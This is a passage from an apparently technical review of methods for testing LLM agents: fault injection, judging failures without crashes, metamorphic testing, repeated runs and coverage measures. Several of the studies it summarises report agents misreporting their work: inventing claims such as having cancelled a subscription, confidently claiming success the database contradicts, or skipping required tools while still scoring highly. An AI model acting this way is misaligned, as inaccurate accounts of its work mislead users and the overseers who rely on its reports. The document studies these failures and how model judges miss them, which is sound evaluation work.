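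That fall is weak evidence of how models handle false content, because permanent explicit errors made up about two thirds of the fault profile, and an agent can't do much with a tool that always fails. *AgentCheck* (2026), which alters MCP tool results in twelve ways, separates tool failures from bad data. Agents averaged 8.6 to 10 out of 10 on faults in tool execution but only 4.2 to 5.2 on faults in data quality.

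Random generation covers more variations but makes results harder to judge. If MCP-Injector replaces a word in a tool result, nobody has established whether the word matters to the task or whether the agent could have known it was wrong. Iannillo and colleagues therefore used a language model to score the final answers. The model gave 9.8 out of 10 for task fulfilment to a run in which the agent did unit conversions from memory instead of calling the tools it was supposed to use. A fixed test case can avoid this problem because someone has worked out the contradiction beforehand, but that takes effort for every kind of fault.

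Another option is to compare each faulted run with a clean one. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) does this after injecting a wrong argument that still fits the tool's schema. The comparison resembles a metamorphic test, which checks whether related runs differ as they should.

None of these studies uses the result of one run to choose the next fault, as a coverage-guided fuzzer would.

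### A proposal to fuzz delegation

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026) suggests fuzzing the channels through which agents delegate work. A tester would systematically alter the messages between agents, measure how later agents' behaviour changed, and map which handoffs pass on or amplify each distortion.

This is a proposal made in one paragraph of a review of testing methods, with no tool or experimental results. Richard and colleagues note that many of the methods they discuss are at the preprint stage and have not been validated under command-and-control conditions.

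The paragraph also does not specify how a tester would recognise a failure. A change in behaviour might be harmless, or might have occurred without the altered message. Elsewhere, the review recommends repeating identical runs to measure normal variation, which would help a tester judge whether the altered message caused the change.

The closest experiment appeared in October. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, injected faults from a fixed list into messages between agents, in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. They called a failure silent if the run continued without any immediate sign of trouble and later failed. Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the share depended on the fault:

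| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content changed | 26.3% |
| Old message replayed | 10.0% |
| Request for work lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or too late | 0% |

The figure for missing content depends on a strict definition of failure. In one example, a checking agent wrongly accepted a message that lacked three required fields, and the run counted as a failure even though the user would have received the expected answer.

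The experiment gives a partial version of the map that Richard and colleagues want. Under injected faults, workflows with a single route for evidence succeeded about 3% of the time, compared with 53% for a workflow that also sent the evidence directly to the deciding agent. Most of this advantage appeared when the fault hit the final handoff of evidence, where the direct route still carried an intact copy. On a matched set of runs, adding a route turned 19–27% of failures into successes, while switching models did so for only 0.2–4.5%.

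Zhou and colleagues ran their agents in AutoGen and didn't test A2A. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can inject a fault when an agent sends or receives an A2A message. The tool applies rules the tester configured and doesn't search for new faults.

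## Judging failures that leave no crash

To decide that an agent has failed, a tester has to know something about what it should have done. Software testers call this the oracle problem. In 2015, Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed 694 publications on it in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They treat an oracle *D* as a function that accepts or rejects a test run, and compare it with an imaginary oracle *G* that is always right:

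- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), so every run it accepts is correct and it misses no failures.
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), so it accepts every correct run and raises no false alarms.

The crash oracle is nearly complete but far from sound, since it accepts the traveller's wrong booking.

Barr and colleagues sort the publications by where the oracle comes from. In 317 of them it is a formal specification. In 245, testers derive it from something else, such as documentation, an older version of the program or a related run. Another 76 rely on obvious signs of trouble such as crashes, and 56 deal with having no automatic oracle, so that a person has to judge. Agent testers mostly use four kinds:

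| Oracle | What the tester must know beforehand | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on observed effects, as in ToFu | Which effects are required or forbidden | Misses whatever no rule describes |
| A known injected fault | What changed, and what evidence contradicts it | Blames an agent that had no way to notice; covers only the injected faults |
| A relation between runs | How the results should be related | Misses errors that the runs share; raises false alarms if the change altered the meaning |
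| Judgement by a model | The task, and usually some criteria | Approves plausible mistakes; rejects correct runs |

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared rules with model judges on runs containing known faults. Mohammadi scripted 100 correct runs of a customer-support agent and made 300 faulty ones by changing a single step in each, with 50 faults of each of six types. A checker with eight rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, and it raised no false alarms. A ninth rule, which required tools to be called in a fixed order, caught all 50 faults of one missed type, calls to the wrong tool. However, it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed.

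A small model used as a judge and told to check each step caught all 200 faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged, and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. It did badly on the reply itself, missing 41 of the 50 cases in which the agent followed the procedure but added an invented claim, such as that it had cancelled a subscription.

Mohammadi also gave the same model only the customer's request and the final reply. For the four fault types that don't affect the reply, the model flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type. It flagged the correct originals of those runs equally often, because the text it read was identical. A judge's detection rate therefore means little without the rate at which it flags matching correct runs.

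A judge can also record a failure that is never reported. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a company's agent for ordering food and drink. In 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the automatic quality gate flagged none. The judge's notes on 220 conversations described 114 problems with order confirmation or the contents of the basket. The judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its scoring sheet had no suitable category. The gate also did not use the judge's scores.

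### Checking a relation instead of an answer

A metamorphic test compares related runs, so the tester doesn't need the correct result of any single run. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates *e*ˣ. A tester may not know *e*⁰·³, but multiplying the outputs for 0.3 and −0.3 must give 1. In general, a metamorphic relation has the form:

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ))

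If the inputs are related by *R*ᵢ, the outputs must be related by *R*ₒ. ToolFuzz's comparison of synonymous requests is partly a check of this kind, and 46% of its reports were false alarms.

For an agent, the outputs to compare are usually what it did, not what it wrote. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) counts two task descriptions as equivalent if they should leave the system in the same final state, such as the same booked meeting. Suppose the travel agency's agent has booked 3 April for the request with 03/04/2027. The tester could try three follow-up requests:

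| Follow-up request | Expected booking | Actual booking | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same date, different sentence | The same date | 3 April | Holds, though both are wrong |
| "4 March 2027" | The same date | 4 March | Violated |
| "03/13/2027" | Nine days later | 13 March | Violated |

In the last row, the server rejects the copied date because there is no thirteenth month, and the model corrects it. The new flight is then 21 days before the first one instead of nine days after it.

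As with ToolFuzz's synonyms, the two relations that expose the mistake depend on knowing that the traveller writes the month first. But a tester who knows that can work out the correct date for every request and doesn't need a relation. For recorded traffic of unknown origin, a relation among three runs would be more useful. If "4 March 2027" and "3 April 2027" lead to different bookings, then the agent should respond to "03/04/2027" with a question, whichever date the traveller meant. This relation would raise a false alarm if the agent had a good reason for its reading, such as an American billing address.

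Relations could also cover how agents work together. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, suggests that, under well-defined constraints, changing the order of a system's agent calls should not change the final answer. This relation would suit ShortsMaker's voice actor and graphic designer, which work independently, but not its director.

### The LLMORPH experiments

The largest body of evidence on metamorphic testing of language models comes from text tasks in which the models use no tools. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and implements 36 of them in a tool called LLMORPH. It reports 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now old models. Each test compares at least two outputs. The tasks were answering questions about a passage,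 deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two things in a text.

A shorter paper on the tool, *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), gives an example. A passage states that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asks what features glaciers form. The model correctly answered "unknown". After LLMORPH added random spaces, the model answered "cirque". The two answers should match, so LLMORPH reports a failure without determining which one is right.

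On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation, ranging from 0% to 80% across the 36 relations. The researchers checked a sample of the violations by hand to find out how many were real faults. According to the main study's results section, 62% were true positives, so about 38% were false alarms. Terragni later repeated the 62% as a true-positive rate. The study's introduction is ambiguous because it gives a "true positive (FP) rate of around 60%". The number of checked violations is less certain, since the introduction and both later papers give 937 and the results section gives 967.

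The sample contains about three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that fails constantly counts no more than one that rarely fails. The share of real faults among all of the roughly 99,000 violations could therefore be quite different from the sample's 62%.

Most false alarms arose because LLMORPH changed the input too much or too little. One misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", so a different answer could hardly be counted as a fault. Other false alarms came from the similarity score LLMORPH uses to decide whether two free-text answers mean the same thing. The score sometimes failed to match "unknown" with another phrase for it. Comparing booked dates would avoid these mismatches, but a rewording that changes the request could still cause a false alarm.

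Because the test data came with correct answers, the researchers could also see what the relations missed:

| | First answer correct | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

When the first answer was wrong, the relation still held almost three quarters of the time, usually because the model made a similar mistake on the changed input. Cho and colleagues present the 11% as faults that an ordinary test with labelled answers would miss, but given the false-alarm rate, much of that 11% is probably not faults.

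### Rewording problems for agents

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, applied the method to newer models. They gave seven models 19 science and mathematics problems in eight versions each. One version was unchanged, and others reordered the facts, shortened the text or set the problem in a business context. The models used no tools, so despite its title the study covers reasoning more than agents.

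The researchers scored each solution by its similarity to a reference text and called a response stable if rewording moved the score by less than 0.05. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B, met this standard in 79.6% of cases, and the least stable, gpt-oss-20b, met it in 27.0%. A response could count as unstable because the model gave the same correct answer in different words, so these figures don't measure how often the models were wrong. One of the eight versions adds a misleading contrast, and the researchers don't regard that version as preserving the meaning.

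They conclude that larger models are less robust within a family. Their own table doesn't support this:

| Family | Stable responses, smaller model | Stable responses, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Hermes 4 | 50.7% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss | 27.0% | 64.5% |

On average, the larger model's score changed more than the smaller model's in two families and less in gpt-oss. With 19 problems and a single run of each version, the safest reading is that stability varies a lot between models and that model size doesn't predict it.

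### What repeated runs can establish

Running each version of a request once is a weak test because the model might answer the same version differently on a second run. Suppose an agent books the right date 90% of the time, however the traveller words the request. Two runs will disagree about 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Each disagreement includes a real mistake, but the wording didn't cause it. For systems like this, Barr and colleagues point to statistical metamorphic testing, which compares results over many runs.

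If a failure has probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, then:

chance of at least one failure in *n* runs = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A failure with a 2% chance per run has about a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50 runs. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it needs 149 runs. By the same calculation, if 100 runs produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. For *n* runs without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*. Mohammadi gives 3.6% for his 100 correct runs because he uses a two-sided interval.

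Intermittent failures are hard to judge with a fuzzer, which normally tries each input once. If it sends 1,000 different requests to an agent that has a 2% chance of failing on each one, it will report about 20 failures. Nearly all of those requests will pass when the tester retries them, so the tester might dismiss the failures as flukes and miss the agent's real 2% failure rate.

The rule for combining repeated runs also changes the verdict. The table gives the chance that a test fails under four rules:

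| The test fails if | Failure rate of 2% per run | Failure rate of 30% per run |
|---|---|---|
| The only run fails | 2% | 30% |
| Any of three runs fails | 5.9% | 65.7% |
| Most of three runs fail | 0.1% | 21.6% |
| All three runs fail | Under 0.001% | 2.7% |

Taking a majority is a common way to deal with unreliable tests, but here it hides the very failures the tester is looking for.

Real agents can pass a test on one run and fail it on another. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one model five times on 32 test points. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score had a standard deviation of under one point out of 100, so a stable average can hide inconsistent results on individual tests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and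 found that scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, which turns off the model's deliberate randomness.

Cho and colleagues are less worried about randomness. They reran every violated LLMORPH test nine times and found that 62% failed in at least six of the ten total runs, while the other 38% failed in five or fewer. They didn't rerun tests that had passed. Repetition did little to separate real faults from false alarms, since 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed all ten times.

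*AgentAssay* handles uncertainty about an agent's success rate by adding a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. If it succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the 95% interval for its true rate starts at about 79%, so the test is inconclusive. If it succeeds in 180 of 200 runs, the observed rate is the same, but the interval starts just above 85%, so the agent passes.

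### When the judge makes the same mistake

More runs don't help if the judge makes the same mistake each time. Using a second model to check the first resembles what Barr and colleagues call a pseudo-oracle, a separate version of a program whose output should match the original's. This works only if the two versions were produced independently. Language models share much of their training data, so the judge may make the same mistake as the model it checks. If both read 03/04/2027 as 3 April when it means 4 March, the judge will approve the incorrect booking.

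*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model used to grade others overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

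Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. If two models have the same error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then:

chance that one is wrong when the other is = *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*)

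With *p* at 8% and *ρ* at 0.56, this is about 60%, compared with 8% for independent errors. If an agent's model and its judge had this error rate and correlation, the judge would miss about 60% of the agent's misreadings. Nobody has measured the correlation for misread messages, so the figure is only a guide.

A weaker judge would be more independent but not necessarily better. In the same study, the errors of leading models and small open models correlated at only 0.07, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. By similar arithmetic, such a judge would miss about 45% of the agent's mistakes and reject a third of its correct runs.

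Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues estimate that their main panel of ten provides about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Asking one judge several times is no better. Mohammadi took a majority of three answers from the same model. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and none of the three answers flagged 32 of them. Using a different type of judge may not avoid the problem either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically for making decisions.

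Other results suggest that a model can judge well. Checking a step against a written procedure may be easier than choosing the step, and Mohammadi's judge made no errors on the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. LogicHunter's judge, which could run code to check its own explanations, reached 91% precision. The results were worse when Mohammadi used the same model as both agent and judge. The rule checker flagged 13 of 60 runs, all of which had stopped too early, and the judge caught six of them. It had caught 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi inserted into the scripted runs. The drop could be due to a blind spot shared by the agent and judge, or to the faults themselves, because the seven that the judge missed were of a kind that the scripted runs didn't include.

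Judges can miss silent failures even when they are told what should have happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five judges on customer-service agents that claimed success when the database showed none. He measured how well each judge separated these runs from real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even when the prompt included the full task specification. The judges tended to believe agents that ended confidently. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, but it had learned from labelled runs of the same benchmark and might do worse elsewhere.

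Advani labelled the runs using the database, which already held the answer. A model's judgement matters when the tester has no such answer, as with a booking request from recorded traffic. A shared misreading also does the most damage in those cases.

In that case, it may be better to ask the judge whether the date has two plausible readings than whether the booking is right. A model that would have picked 3 April itself might still identify the ambiguity when asked about it directly. Mohammadi's results give some reason to expect this. His judge saw every step in both conditions, but it flagged 69% of the faults that left the reply unchanged when asked only about the reply, and all of them when asked to check each step.

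## What coverage measures in a learned component

Even a perfect oracle can check only the runs a tester has made. To decide whether more runs are worthwhile, testers of ordinary software look at coverage, usually the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests have run. They can measure an agent's harness this way, as Xiong and colleagues did. Line and branch coverage work badly for the language model because its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers have proposed measuring activity inside the model instead, or the kinds of behaviour that appear in an agent's traces.

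### Why one message covers a model's code

Suppose a programmer had written the travel agency's date handling by hand:

```python
if customer.country == "US":
    month, day = first, second
else:
    day, month = first, second
```

If every test uses an American customer, a coverage tool shows that the last line never ran. The tester learns that the tests could not have caught a mistake in that line, and that a customer from another country would reach it. Coverage is informative here because the programmer gave each case its own branch.

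A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, has no such branch. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between tokens and multiplies the results by its weights. The code for these steps is short and runs in the same order for every message. Its few branches handle things like the length of the input and when to stop writing. Many large models also select which of several groups of weights to use for each token, but the same code makes that selection every time.

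A one-word greeting runs nearly all of the model's code, and a request for 03/04/2027 runs the same lines whether the model reads the date as March 4 or April 3.

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage counts neurons instead of branches. A neuron in this sense is one of the numbers that a network calculates on the way to its output, and its value for a particular input is its activation. The tester chooses a threshold *t* and counts a neuron as covered once its activation reaches *t* for at least one test input. For a set of neurons *N* and a set of test inputs *D*:

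NC(*D*) = |{*n* ∈ *N* : max activation of *n* over *D* ≥ *t*}| / |*N*|

Suppose a tiny network has four neurons, and a tester sends it two requests:

| Neuron | Activation, first request | Activation, second request |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first request covers only A, so coverage is 25%. The second adds B and raises coverage to 50%, so a coverage-guided fuzzer would keep it. With a threshold of 0.75, the second request adds nothing and the fuzzer would discard it. With a threshold of 0.25, the two requests cover all four neurons, so no later input could raise coverage, even if it made the network behave in a new way.

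Branch coverage, unlike neuron coverage, needs no threshold, because a branch either ran or didn't. A programmer can usually tell what an unused branch is for and write a test that reaches it. Nobody designs a neuron to handle a particular case, so a tester can't tell from a low activation what kind of request the tests are missing.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, trace neural network coverage to DeepXplore, a testing framework published by Pei and colleagues in 2017. Most of the early work tested image classifiers. In 2019, Dong and colleagues reported only a limited correlation between coverage and a network's robustness, and Harel-Canada and colleagues asked in the title of a 2020 paper whether neuron coverage was a meaningful measure. Other researchers kept proposing new criteria, including some based on groups of neurons instead of single ones.

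### Tests on transformer language models

In October 2026, Ren and colleagues evaluated seven of these criteria on transformer language models:

| Criterion | What raises coverage |
|---|---|
| NC | An activation reaches a threshold of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 |
| KMNC | An activation falls in a new section of its range in the training data, which the tester divides into 10, 50 or 100 sections |
| NBC | An activation goes above or below its range in the training data |
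| SNAC | An activation goes above that range |
| NLC, NLC+ | The neurons in a layer vary more, separately or together |
| CC | The test data reveal more of the causal links between neurons |

The study left out criteria that follow paths through several layers, because the number of paths grows exponentially. The models were BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, LLaMA and T5, the newest from 2023 and the largest with 7 billion parameters. Four of the six tasks were classification, such as sorting news stories or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The other two were translation and summarisation, and none of the six involved tools.

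A transformer computes a separate set of activations for each token, and the researchers averaged them over the whole text. In a long agent conversation, one ambiguous date would probably barely change that average.

To find out whether errors raise coverage, the researchers took 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly. They then made small changes to characters or words to create two more sets of the same size. In one set the model's answer stayed the same, and in the other it changed. The table shows how much each set added to coverage, in percentage points, for the decoder-only models (the type that most chatbots use):

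| Criterion | Added by harmless changes | Added by changes that caused errors |
|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| NBC | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| CC | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The abstract gives the average coverage advantage of the error-causing inputs as 0.32%. The results section also gives 0.28%, and the figures in its table average about 0.23 percentage points. All three differences are tiny, and by the table's figures, harmless changes increased coverage about 95% as much as error-causing ones did. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so errors seem to affect coverage, but too weakly to help a tester spot them.

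This test is slightly biased against coverage as a guide for fuzzing, because a fuzzer also keeps harmless inputs to build on. A better test is whether a fuzzer finds more errors when it uses coverage.

Ren and colleagues ran that test as well. They started from 1,000 inputs and generated 10,000 variants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided versions kept a variant for further changes if it raised coverage. On the classification tasks, the number of variants that changed the model's answer was:

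| Method | Errors per 10,000 variants |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by NC | 1,604 |
| Guided by SNAC | 1,801 |
| Guided by NBC | 1,815 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

The original criterion, NC, made no difference beyond chance. All three criteria together raised the share of errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The abstract and results table agree on this gain, but the introduction gives it as 3.35%.

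Even the larger figure may overstate what coverage contributed. The guided fuzzer built new changes on top of earlier ones, while the random baseline seems to have changed only the original inputs. Repeated changes move a text further from the original, so the model is more likely to answer differently, and the right answer may have changed too. A baseline that kept random variants for further changes would separate the effect of coverage from the effect of accumulated changes. The study also gives no running time for the random method. The guided fuzzer with all three criteria took about 265 seconds on classification and more than two hours on translation and summarisation, and the random method might have found as many errors if it had run for longer.

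Neuron coverage did better as a measure of variety. The researchers compared the 5,000 original inputs with two sets of slight variants of a small sample, one set larger than the other. Coverage should be highest for the originals and lowest for the smaller set of variants. On classification, it ranked the three sets correctly in 26 of 33 configurations, each combining a model with a coverage criterion and its setting. Including the generation tasks, the total was 44 of 55 (the paper gives 56, but its tables contain 55). In a similar test, in 30 of 33 configurations, coverage was correctly higher for inputs from two categories than for the same number from one category.

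Most of the exceptions came from NLC and NLC+, or from thresholds that were too low. With a threshold of 0.25, the original inputs alone covered 100% of BERT's neurons, so more inputs could not raise the figure. The same inputs covered 96.6% of Llama's neurons at 0.25 and 37.1% at 0.75. A neuron coverage figure therefore means little without the threshold.

A tester could use neuron coverage to avoid filling a set of seeds with near-copies. The study doesn't show whether a method that needs less computation, such as comparing the texts directly, would do this as well.

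Neuron coverage also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that offer a model only as a service don't normally provide. *RACC* (2026) adds that the computation makes neuron criteria impractical for large language models. Ren and colleagues did compute neuron coverage at 7 billion parameters, though they suggest measuring only part of the network in much larger models. *RACC* instead measures coverage along a few directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to safety concepts. This reduces the computation and gives each coverage item a meaning, but somebody has to choose the concepts. A tester who wanted to cover ambiguous dates would first have to find a direction that represents them.

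### Five measures of an agent's behaviour

A trace is available even when the model's activations are not, at least to someone who runs the agent. *AgentAssay* defines five coverage measures that a tester can calculate from traces, including ones already recorded, so they need no new model calls:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Where the total comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools called / tools available | The agent's list of tools |
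| Paths | Different sequences of actions and tools / estimated number of such sequences | A statistical estimate, or a diagram of the workflow |
| States | 1 − *e*^(−*s*/*λ*), where *s* is the number of different states seen | A constant *λ*, set from earlier runs |
| Boundaries | Extreme argument values tried / all extreme values | The permitted range of each tool's arguments |
| Models | Models tested / models the agent should support | The developer's list |

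The overall score is the geometric mean of the five, so a zero on any of them makes it zero too. Ordinary code can do most of the counting, but the tester has to decide how close to an extreme value is close enough.

Tools, boundaries and models have a natural total. The number of possible paths is usually unknown and may be infinite, so *AgentAssay* borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the runs contain *d* different paths, of which *f*₁ occurred once and *f*₂ occurred twice, then:

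estimated total = *d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

The idea is that many paths seen only once suggest many more not seen at all. Suppose the travel agency's agent has followed 12 different paths, four of them once and two of them twice. The estimated total is 16, so path coverage is 75%. The next run could change this in two ways:

| Next run | Estimated total | Path coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a path not seen before | 19.25 | 68% |
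| Repeats a path seen once before | 13.5 | 89% |

The score rises when a run repeats a known path, and *AgentAssay* acknowledges that it can fall temporarily when a run finds a new one. This is reasonable for an estimate of how much remains unseen, but a fuzzer that kept whichever inputs raised the score would end up repeating known paths. The estimate also covers only the paths that similar requests would produce. If the tester never sends an ambiguous date, the runs don't show how the agent handles one.

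The state measure has no total number of states to divide by, so it uses a constant, *λ*, which is the number of different states the tester expects for this type of agent. If tests have reached 50 states, coverage is 86% with *λ* at 25 and 39% with *λ* at 100. *AgentAssay* describes the choice of *λ* as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the tester needs test results to set the constant used to measure the tests' coverage.

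The tester also decides which details make two states different. If the date counts, the wrong booking for 3 April and the correct one for 4 March are different states, but every other date also creates a new state, so a fuzzer could raise coverage indefinitely by changing the day. If the date doesn't count, the two bookings are the same state. The other four measures don't distinguish them either, since both bookings use the same model, call the same tool in the same order and involve no extreme values.

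*AgentAssay* states that higher coverage is associated with finding more faults, and refers to its experiments for confirmation. Those experiments consisted of 7,605 trials of five models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks. One of the seven configurations in the first part is for coverage analysis, but the results for that part report only tokens, cost and response time, with no coverage scores or fault counts.

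The study's main positive result concerns a different feature, a numerical summary of each run's behaviour. Comparing these summaries detected changes with a reported power of 86%, while comparing pass rates detected none. But every agent passed all its tasks, so there were no known failures to detect, and the changes may have been harmless. Experiments with deliberately introduced faults are still in preparation. *AgentAssay* also describes a procedure that finds the measure with the lowest coverage and generates a test to raise it, but doesn't report how well this works.

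### Instructions as the list to cover

Another way to get a total is to count the instructions the agent has been given. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, June 2026) does this for skills, which are documents of reusable instructions that an agent loads for a type of work, such as editing spreadsheets. It turns each testable instruction into a constraint with a condition and a required behaviour. For example, when an agent puts calculated values into a spreadsheet, one constraint requires it to calculate them with Excel formulas.

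A run covers the constraint if the agent adds calculated values, which is the condition for the constraint to apply. The run then passes or fails depending on whether the agent used formulas, and either result counts as coverage. If the agent never adds a calculated value, the constraint is uncovered, and the run doesn't test whether the agent would follow it.

A language model extracted constraints from 202 skills, and people then removed duplicates and split constraints that combined several requirements, which left 4,283. How constraints are split affects the coverage score. For example, if a run covers eight of ten constraints, its coverage is 80%. If a reviewer then splits one of the eight, a constraint on dates, into five constraints for five date formats, and the run used two of those formats, coverage falls to 64% (9 of 14) although the run hasn't changed. FLARE's two coverage measures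 similarly depend on lists that a model writes.

Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, identified which constraints each trace covered. On a sample of 359 decisions, it agreed with human reviewers 88.58% of the time, while two reviewers agreed with each other 98.05% of the time. The model's agreement with reviewers fell to 81.89% when it also had to determine whether the agent had passed.

Tan and colleagues applied the method to SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks that come with skills, and ran each task three times with five combinations of agent and model:

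| Agent and model | Constraints covered | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 38.7% | 52.9% |
| OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.5% | 40.2% |
| OpenHands with GLM 5.1 | 41.6% | 37.6% |
| OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.7% | 33.0% |

More than half of the instructions never came into play. The differences between the rows are less certain because they span only seven points, about 11% of the judge's decisions differed from people's, and the researchers checked the judge only on runs by the first agent in the table.

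The unused instructions are the most useful result for a tester, because each describes a missing test. If a booking skill told the agent to ask about dates with two readings, and that instruction was uncovered, the tester would know to send such a date. The request for 03/04/2027 would cover the instruction, and the silent booking would fail it, provided the judge noticed the ambiguity. Without that instruction, the same request would add no coverage. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) proposes a similar measure for software that a model writes from a prompt. It uses the prompt's requirements as the list to cover, so testing a behavior the prompt leaves out would add no coverage there either.

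Tan and colleagues don't test whether task sets with higher coverage find more failures. In their data, runs that completed the task covered about ten points more than runs that failed, probably because an agent that gets further through a task meets more of the instructions. (The study seems to average these figures differently from those in the table, since Claude Code's overall 38.7% is below the lowest figure for either group.) Agents also violated about 27% of the covered constraints in runs that completed the task. The benchmark's check on the final result doesn't report those violations, though some may not have mattered.

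For each failed task, the researchers also picked out violated instructions that might have contributed to the failure, made them more prominent in the skill, and reran the task three times. On average, 16.0% of the reruns succeeded, from 30.7% for Codex down to 7.0% for OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Some of these attempts would have succeeded without the edit. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time will often fail the first run and then succeed in 30% of later ones. Tan and colleagues offer the three attempts as a safeguard against chance, but repeating the edited version doesn't show how often the original would have succeeded. They would also need to rerun the failed tasks with the unedited skills. The recovery rates follow the same order as the completion rates in the table, which is what chance would produce, although better models might also make better use of the edits.

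Generating new tests from uncovered constraints would bring the method close to coverage-guided fuzzing. Tan and colleagues leave this as an open question.

### No accepted standard

Test adequacy is how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a system by some stated measure. In August 2026, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* reported that agent testing has no widely accepted standard for it. Developers instead choose edge cases from their knowledge of the subject, sample traces, group similar requests, or set an acceptable failure rate. These methods may suit a particular project, but they don't let anyone compare how thorough two teams' tests are. The paper lists a formal measure of adequacy as one of three open problems for the field.

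A proposed standard would need evidence that it predicts how many failures the tests find. Researchers could build several test sets of the same size but with different coverage, run them on the same agents, and count the confirmed failures. The sets must be the same size because a larger one would usually have higher coverage and find more failures. Neither *AgentAssay* nor *Skill Coverage* reports such an experiment. The guided generation by Ren and colleagues comes closest, but it used classification tasks with known answers, which agent testers often lack.

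The standard would also have to specify how many times a test must cover each item. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that a single run may not characterise an agent's behaviour in a given situation. Running each of the 87 SkillsBench tasks 149 times, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 2% of runs, would take 12,963 runs for each combination of agent and model, compared with the 261 that Tan and colleagues made. If the extra runs met the same conditions, coverage would stay the same, even though the runs would show much more about how reliably the agent follows its instructions.
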